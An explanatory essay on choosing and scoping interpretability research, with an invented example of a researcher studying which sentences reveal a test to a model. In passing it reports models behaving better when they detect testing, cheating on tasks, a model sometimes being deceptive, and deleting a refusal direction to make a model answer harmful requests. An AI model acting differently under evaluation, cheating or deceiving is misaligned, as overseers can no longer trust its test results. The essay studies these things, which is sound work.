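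Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also MATS scholars, did a project of this kind on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model its developers had started from. The two made very different predictions at only a few points, often at the start of a sentence beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The ordinary model was also fairly good at reconsidering when it continued from "Wait". They guessed that the extra training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider. They had not planned to at the start, but they then tested this by building a hybrid in which the ordinary model did the writing and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

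The team thinks pure exploration takes more research taste than focused work, so it often suggests that less experienced people mix the two by setting a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days, and then keeping or changing the task. It advises anyone who goes through several rounds of exploration without confirming anything interesting to consider focused work for a while.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely. Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on one earlier. One of his MATS projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the model's assistant persona, which raised the practical question of whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak.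 A strict two-week limit might have ended this project too early. But Lindsey's team has two advantages that few beginners have. It is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is a good chance of finding something interesting, and Google DeepMind credits it with great research taste.

### An invented example

The person, results and numbers in this example are invented. Mira has just finished an online course and is fascinated by induction heads, model components that continue repeated text. She spends four days working out how one in a two-layer model detects that a word has appeared before. By Nanda's rules, this is a good first project. It would be a poor longer project, because researchers already understand induction heads fairly well and the model is very different from the ones people worry about.

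Mira therefore keeps the question that fascinates her, how a network recognises something familiar, and studies it in a current model. Some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, and tests often contain stock phrases. She wonders which sentences reveal a test to the model. She chooses a recent model with public weights, gives it office tasks in which it could cheat, and allows herself two weeks.

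She explores freely for the first week. She subtracts the model's activations on a realistic request from its activations on an obvious test, which gives her a direction that seems to represent "this is a test". Some sentences push the activations much further in this direction than others. By the eighth day, she has a hypothesis that the sentence that pushes them furthest also does the most to stop the model from cheating.

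To test it, she writes 100 new scenarios, each with five sentences that might give the test away, and uses the activations to predict which sentence matters most. She then checks each prediction by rewriting one sentence at a time in more natural words that carry the same information, running the model many times, and seeing which change makes it cheat most. She doesn't delete the sentences because the model might then cheat more just from losing an instruction.

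She also tries the easiest alternative, asking the model which sentence most suggests a test. The table shows how often each method picks the right sentence.

| Scenarios | Asking the model | Reading its activations | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's written reasoning mentions a test (70) | 50 | 44 | 14 |
| Model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test (30) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| All (100) | 58 | 61 | 20 |

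Overall, her method beats asking by three scenarios, which could easily be luck. Her hypothesis looks right much more often than guessing would explain, but asking would work about as well for getting the answer.

The 30 scenarios in the middle row are more interesting. When the model never mentions a test, asking it is barely better than guessing, while reading the activations gives the right answer more than half the time. This is where a safety team would most need help, since the model's written reasoning contains no clue. But splitting results in enough different ways can often produce a pattern like this, so Mira uses her one extension to write 60 new scenarios of this kind. Before running them, she writes down that she will stop unless reading the activations again works clearly better than asking.

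She also learns what she likes during the month. If she enjoyed writing the scenarios as much as reading the activations, she might be just as happy in evaluations or control. If she was bored whenever prompting was enough, she has a better reason to stay with interpretability than she had after the course.

### Does judging by results crowd out understanding?

One critic thinks this approach is a trap because interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but then have to compete with people who only write prompts. The critic pictures two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for changing what it does. If the second becomes the only visible sign of progress, researchers will keep whatever beats the simple method and drop work that taught them something. Mira's overall result shows the danger, since she learned something true about the model but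 has almost nothing to show on the second scoreboard.

The critic's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that they can't trace a description to a particular part of the activations, and that the describing model could include things that aren't in them. The critic fears that safety teams would end up monitoring invented thoughts, and wants researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving a chosen measure.

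Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model behaves as it does can predict the effect of changing something, then check. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, deleting that direction should make the model answer harmful ones. The team considers comparisons with rival methods crucial when researchers are offering a new method, but less important when they are offering an explanation. By that standard, Mira's 61 correct predictions are some evidence of understanding, even though asking the model gave 58.

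The explanation of clock arithmetic would pass such a test too, because Nanda and his colleagues could say which frequencies the network needed and then delete them. It would break the rule about where to start, because the network was tiny. The rules therefore allow research aimed at understanding, but they favour doing it on current models.

Part of the objection still holds. A prediction can come true for the wrong reason, and a two-week check could still end the slow, open-ended work that Richard Ngo defends. The team concedes that its approach may miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of the field should do curiosity-driven basic science. But the team expects such science to be over-represented because many researchers find it the most appealing, so it wants the next researcher to move towards practical work.

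### When to change areas

These rules help someone who has already chosen interpretability to use it well, but they don't settle whether that person should be in the field. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety focus too much on how neglected an area is, and assume that researchers can switch areas more easily than they can. He thinks the best junior researchers are much better than the merely decent ones, and isn't sure that the best would be as good in another area. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found it hard to believe that someone aged 19 or 20 could be very well suited to mechanistic interpretability but not to control.

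Nanda describes three kinds of people. Some are so driven, clever and flexible that they would succeed almost anywhere. Others are excellent at experiments, a skill that control researchers tell him they value too. The third group is motivated by interpretability itself and its quick feedback, and might manage to do ordinary machine learning, but with much less enthusiasm. If this is right, only the third group has a strong reason to stay in a crowded area. He also thinks people judge their own fit badly, so he wants them to apply to several areas and not rule themselves out.

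Charbel-Raphaël Segerie uses interpretability in his teaching because it engages students so well, but he would then direct most of them to other research. When he once followed a talk on the risks from AI with a presentation on interpretability, someone said they didn't understand the point of doing it. A teacher could respond to that doubt by introducing other work. But Segerie admits that he has steered too many people towards interpretability, so a teacher who plans to redirect students later may not do it. One of Nanda's MATS alumni, Cody Rushing, moved to full-time control research at Redwood Research, and Nanda says he sometimes advises people to take opportunities outside interpretability.

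Segerie also cites the maxim "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately", from an essay on charity that advises donors to seek warm feelings and effective help separately, because one purchase is rarely the best way to get both. He uses it to criticise people who want interpretability to achieve too many things at once. A newcomer could apply the same idea by choosing a job for its impact and solving puzzles at weekends. This could suit someone who finds several areas tolerable, but it would not have helped Daniel Tan, who couldn't make himself want to do SAE research.

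Google DeepMind thinks people can often find interest and impact in the same job. It accepts that satisfying work can make researchers much more productive, and cites the question of why Claude Opus 4.5 is sometimes deceptive as one that is both enjoyable and useful to study. The team admits that its members might not choose such projects if they followed curiosity alone.

### Does the advice work?

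The people who give this advice support it mainly with their own experience. Google DeepMind's team found its study of Gemini 3's training records much less productive before it had a goal. But the same researchers judged the work before and after they had one, and it may have become more productive because they got better at reading the records. The team's worked examples are simplified accounts of projects that succeeded, so they can't show how often a two-week limit ends a project that would have worked.

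Nanda's record at MATS, where beginners often publish within a few months, suggests that his methods help people produce research. But MATS selects its fellows carefully, weekly help from a mentor may matter more than the length of their projects, and a published paper doesn't show that its author chose the right area. When Wiblin asked how much young people differ in suitability, Nanda said he had no data from randomised trials and was relying on intuition.

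Newcomers don't need strong evidence to risk a weekend or even two weeks on an area, but such short trials can mislead them when they compare areas. A beginner can get a result in interpretability within days, while a project in scalable oversight may take longer to show anything. Someone who gives each area two weeks and stays where they make the most progress could choose interpretability just because it is quicker. John Wentworth thinks this is how the field fills up with people working on easy problems. Google DeepMind allows longer time limits where feedback is slow, such as in the design of new model architectures. A newcomer could make a similar allowance by asking a mentor in each area what a promising project usually looks like after two weeks.
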